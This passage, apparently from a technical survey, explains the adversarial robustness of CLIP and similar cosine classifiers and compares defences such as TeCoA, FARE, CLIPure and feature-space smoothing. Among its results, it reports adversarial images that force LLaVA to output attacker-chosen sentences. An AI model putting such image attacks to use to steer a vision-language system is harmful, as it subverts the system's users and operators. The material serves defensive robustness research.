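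Adversarial training at 8/255 had a much larger effect. It raised the median change to 10.3/255 for dodging and 10.2/255 for impersonation, though a longer attack might find smaller changes. It also lowered accuracy on clean pairs to 91.3%, compared with 99.6% for the ordinary softmax network. Combining adversarial training with the margin losses lowered clean accuracy further, to between 85.0% and 88.9%. The combination made dodging slightly easier, with median changes of 9.8/255 to 9.9/255, and impersonation harder in most cases, with a median change of up to 12.7/255 for SphereFace.

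### CLIP as a cosine classifier

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers trained both on 400 million captioned images so that each image's embedding has a high cosine with its caption's embedding. To classify an image, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose prompt has the highest cosine with the image. The text embeddings act as the class vectors of a cosine classifier. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because adding a class requires only a new prompt.

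*TIMA* (2024) measures the effect of an attack by taking the image's cosine with the most confusing wrong class and subtracting its cosine with the right one. The label is wrong once this number is positive. Suppose a picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.26 with the dog prompt and 0.21 with the cat prompt, and the two prompts have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. The angle between the image's embedding and the boundary between the two classes satisfies

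sin(angle) = (cos θ_dog − cos θ_cat) / distance between the two class vectors

The distance is √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or 0.63, so the sine is 0.05/0.63 and the angle is 4.5 degrees. That is far less than the 48.2 degrees possible with ten evenly spread class vectors. CLIP can't spread its classes like this, because prompts with related meanings have similar embeddings.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested a version of CLIP against the first two attacks in AutoAttack, with 100 steps each. Without an attack, the model was right on 74.9% of ImageNet images and on an average of 73.1% across 13 other datasets. When the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range, both figures fell to 0.0%.

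### Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed the first widely used remedy, TeCoA. It adversarially trains only the image encoder and keeps the class vectors fixed. The cross-entropy loss uses the cosines between the image and the class prompts. TeCoA raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets.

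Schlarmann and colleagues identified two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains CLIP using prompts for ImageNet's classes, which can distort the embedding for other classes. It also uses only the cosine, so an embedding's length can drift during training. This doesn't harm a cosine classifier, but many language models that accept images use CLIP's embedding without normalising it.

Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. For each training image x, it minimises

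max ‖new encoder(x′) − original encoder(x)‖², over all x′ within the budget

FARE fine-tunes CLIP to limit how far an attack can move an image's embedding from the one that the original CLIP gave the clean image. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if an image's new embedding is close to the original one, its cosine with any text is close to the original cosine too. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

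They trained each method on ImageNet at two budgets, with these results:

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other 13 datasets, clean | Other 13, 2/255 | Other 13, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
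| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA did better on ImageNet, whose labels were used in its training. On the other datasets, the two methods trained at 4/255 were about equally robust at 4/255, but FARE kept about seven points more clean accuracy. Both are still much less robust than specialised networks. On CIFAR-10, they had 37.1% and 34.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench average 53% at 8/255. The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP, which wasn't fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 images.

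The fine-tuned encoders also protected LLaVA, a language model that reads images through CLIP's encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded in all 150 cases at 2/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, it never succeeded, even at 4/255. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps because 500 steps had been much less effective against the original encoder.

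### Newer defences for CLIP

Most fine-tuning methods change only the encoder's weights, so an ordinary white-box attack on the finished network tests the whole defence, although a stronger attack may still do better. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) follows this approach, training with perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255 and testing with 100-step PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares its method with seven other fine-tuning methods, including TeCoA and FARE, and reports the highest clean accuracy on most datasets.

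Other defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and process each input before the final comparison. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), for example, proposes a counterattack on the incoming image at test time. An adaptive attack on such a defence must account for this processing, usually by computing gradients through it.

CLIPure is a good example of what can go wrong. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, tried to remove the attack from the embedding itself. One variant uses only cosines:

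1. Encode the image and scale its embedding to length 1.
2. Move the embedding in the direction that most increases its cosine with the prompt "a photo of a.", which names no class.
3. Repeat for ten steps, then classify the result by cosine as usual.

The original results were far above the best on RobustBench. This variant had 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a second variant, which uses a generative model in step 2, had 88.0%.

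Zhang and colleagues later added a correction. Each step of the defence already uses a gradient, so the attack needed the gradient of a gradient. Their code had not kept the information needed to compute it, so the attack followed misleading gradients. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the cosine variant kept only about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) also warn in *TARO* that tests can severely overstate the robustness of this kind of defence if the attack doesn't compute gradients properly through each step.

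Zhang and colleagues also explain why the cosine variant kept CLIP's clean accuracy. The gradient of a cosine is always perpendicular to the embedding, and the defence used a very large step size, so each step swung the embedding far to one side or back again. After ten steps the embedding was close to its original direction, so the defence hardly changed the classifier, although it hid the gradient.

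The generative variant kept 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack, but only 0.1% when Zhang and colleagues re-tested it with BPDA, an attack that replaces a defence's gradient with a simple approximation. Their original BPDA test had given 94.6% accuracy, so readers can learn little from an attack's name about how well researchers implemented it.

*MANI-Pure* (2025) cleans the image with a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step, before passing it to CLIP. Using a smaller version of CLIP, it reports 71.88% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.53% under BPDA. In the same tests, CLIPure kept 59.18% under BPDA and 64.26% under AutoAttack. CLIPure's accuracy later fell almost to zero, so high accuracy under these attacks is weak evidence that the other defences are robust.

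### Feature-space smoothing

A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem, because it covers every attack within the budget. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, prove a lower limit on the cosine between the embeddings of a clean image and an attacked one. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, normalises the embedding of each noisy copy and averages them. The guarantee depends on how much noise alone moves the embedding:

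S = ½ (1 + average cosine between the noisy embeddings and the clean one)

If an attack changes the image by an L2 length of at most ε, then

cos(smoothed embedding of x′, clean embedding of x) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The result holds when Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ.

Suppose the average cosine under noise is 0.95, so S is 0.975 and Φ⁻¹(S) is 1.96. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the lower limit on the cosine is 2Φ(1.46) − 1, or 0.86, so the attack can turn the embedding by at most 31 degrees. At ε = 0.5, the limit falls to 0.66, which allows a turn of up to 48 degrees.

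The label is safe if this largest turn is smaller than the angle to the nearest class boundary. Suppose the clean embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with the correct class vector and 0.1 with the closest wrong one, and the two class vectors are perpendicular. The formula used for the dog gives sin(angle) = 0.8/1.41, so the boundary is 34 degrees away. The label is guaranteed up to an ε of about 0.30, which includes 0.25 but not 0.5. The dog image, only 4.5 degrees from its boundary, would get no guarantee at all at this noise level.

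CLIP's embeddings change a lot under noise, so Xia and colleagues added a small denoising network before the encoder and another after it to make the embeddings steadier, without changing CLIP's own weights. For classification, they trained a cosine layer on 50 ImageNet classes and tested it on 2,500 images at a noise level of σ = 0.5. They compared their method with ordinary randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is guaranteed.

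| L2 budget | Feature-space smoothing | Ordinary randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| 0.50 | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| 0.75 | 63.6% | 63.2% |
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 53.0% |

Without the two extra networks, certified accuracy at 0.5 was 37.0%. Clean accuracy with them was 95.9%, but choosing among 50 classes is much easier than among ImageNet's usual 1,000.

The guarantee was much weaker when CLIP matched images to captions without a trained final layer. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of clean images. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 19.6% at a budget of 0.125 and 9.3% at 0.5. Xia and colleagues attribute the weaker guarantee to captions with overlapping meanings, which put the decision boundaries very close to the images.

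These budgets are also small for images of this size. CLIP usually takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each value by only 0.33/255. The attacks on the original CLIP are allowed to change every value by 2/255, which amounts to an L2 change of about 3, well beyond the guarantee.

The guarantee comes from the smoothing. Averaging any score between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise limits how fast the average can change as the image changes, and the proof applies this to ½(1 + cosine). Normalisation helps by keeping the score between 0 and 1 and letting the proof turn an inner product into a cosine. The original CLIP also compares normalised embeddings, but without smoothing it has no such guarantee.

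Xia and colleagues also attacked the smoothed system directly. Their strongest attack was designed to minimise the cosine between the attacked and clean embeddings. At an L2 budget of 16, fewer than 1% of CLIP's attacked images still had a cosine above 0.5, yet classification accuracy was 86.2%, almost the same as at an L2 budget of 0.5. The attack had turned the embeddings a long way, but not towards another class. An attack that raised the cosine with each wrong class vector would be a much better test of accuracy.

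The same caution applies to their results for LLaVA at a budget of 16/255. Under one published attack, smoothing raised its classification accuracy from 3.8% to 87.2%. Without smoothing, FARE reached 24.8% and TeCoA 29.0%. The attacker had access to the encoder and both added networks, but the attacks kept their original configurations, and the budget was far larger than the guarantee covers.
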